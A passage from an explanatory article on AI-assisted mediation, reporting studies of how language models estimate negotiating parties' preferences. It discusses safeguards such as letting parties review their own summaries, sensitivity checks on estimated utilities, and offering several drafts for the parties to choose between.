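| From offers only | 45% | 56% |
| The language model guesses the scores directly | 40% | 32% |

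Most of the improvement from 37 to 62 per cent came from the formal model of offers, which doesn't use language. Adding language raised the rate by another 6 percentage points, which is at the edge of statistical significance with 500 runs each. Language made almost no difference when only the leader estimated preferences. When success meant agreement by at least five parties, including the two with a veto, the method without language did slightly better, at 92 per cent against 89.

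The estimates were rough. The leader's mean squared error was 159 with language, 189 without it and 163 when the model guessed the scores directly. According to the published scores, an agent that gave every option the same score of about 10 would also have had an error of 189, without knowing anything about which options the others preferred. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how useful an estimate is in a negotiation. The model's direct guesses had nearly the lowest error, but when all six agents relied on such guesses, they agreed less often than with no estimates.

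Better estimates may also go unused. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models inferred the other side's preferences fairly well during a negotiation, but that this had little effect on their strategy. They mostly made small adjustments to earlier offers instead of looking for trade-offs. A program that computes a bargaining solution always uses the estimates, but any errors in them can affect the solution.

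Konishi and colleagues assume that what the parties say is broadly true, but people in a real dispute may bluff. Their estimator also doesn't infer the minimum each party would accept, which Nash's formula needs as the disagreement point. The agents had fixed scores, so the study can't show how well the method tracks changing preferences.

### Checks before anyone signs

According to Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, works only from the case file and must disregard demographic information. The system also scores each proposal for quality. These safeguards should reduce invented facts and bias, but they can't ensure that Adri weighs a person's wishes correctly, because the same case file can fit several sets of priorities.

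The person concerned is best placed to notice such a mistake. Bergen and Kraus's system writes a one-page report for the human mediator that ranks the party's priorities and separates firm demands from flexible ones. They warn that such a summary may misrepresent someone's interests. Showing the summary to that person first would be an easy check. In the study of films and moral dilemmas, letting people correct a model's inferences improved its predictions. But a ranked list may not be enough for mediation. Vera can confirm that summers matter more to her than costs without noticing that the model has made them five times as important. Asking her a concrete question, such as whether she would pay $1,000 a year more for one extra summer week, would reveal this.

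Each party should see only their own summary, at least at first. The mediator can still use both sides' values without revealing them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over a price and scored how evenly they shared the gains, from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. When agents learned each other's exact values, instead of only whether a deal was possible, the average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol but fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7.

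A program can also check whether plausible errors in the utilities would change its proposal, by recomputing the solution with slightly different values. In the jersey dispute, if walking away is worth 14 points to the buyer, the solution changes from a full to a partial refund once walking away is worth more than about 42 points to the seller. If the model estimates the seller's value at 40, give or take 10, the program should ask the seller what walking away would mean before recommending either refund. This suits the way mediators often work. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes mediation in which the mediator asks for preferences in rounds instead of requesting complete utilities at the start, so later questions can focus on the preferences that affect the result.

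The last safeguard is to let the parties decide. Mediator.ai's users can reject its proposal, and Hale and Gratch stress that an AI mediator must not impose a solution. This protects people from agreements they can see are worse than no deal, but not from a bad choice among acceptable agreements. Vera would sign the agreement that gives Rosa every summer, which is worth 20 to Vera, if she thought the alternative was a sale worth 0. She might never learn that alternating summers, worth 45 to her, came a close second in the program's calculation.

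Showing the parties several good drafts instead of one would help with this. The Habermas Machine, which writes group statements on questions people disagree about, works in a similar way. According to the post *habermas machine*, participants vote on four candidate statements and criticise the winner, and the system then writes revised versions for another vote. A vote between two people can end in a tie, so each could instead privately rank the best three or four drafts. If a party's ranking contradicts the model's estimates, the program should correct the estimates and search again.
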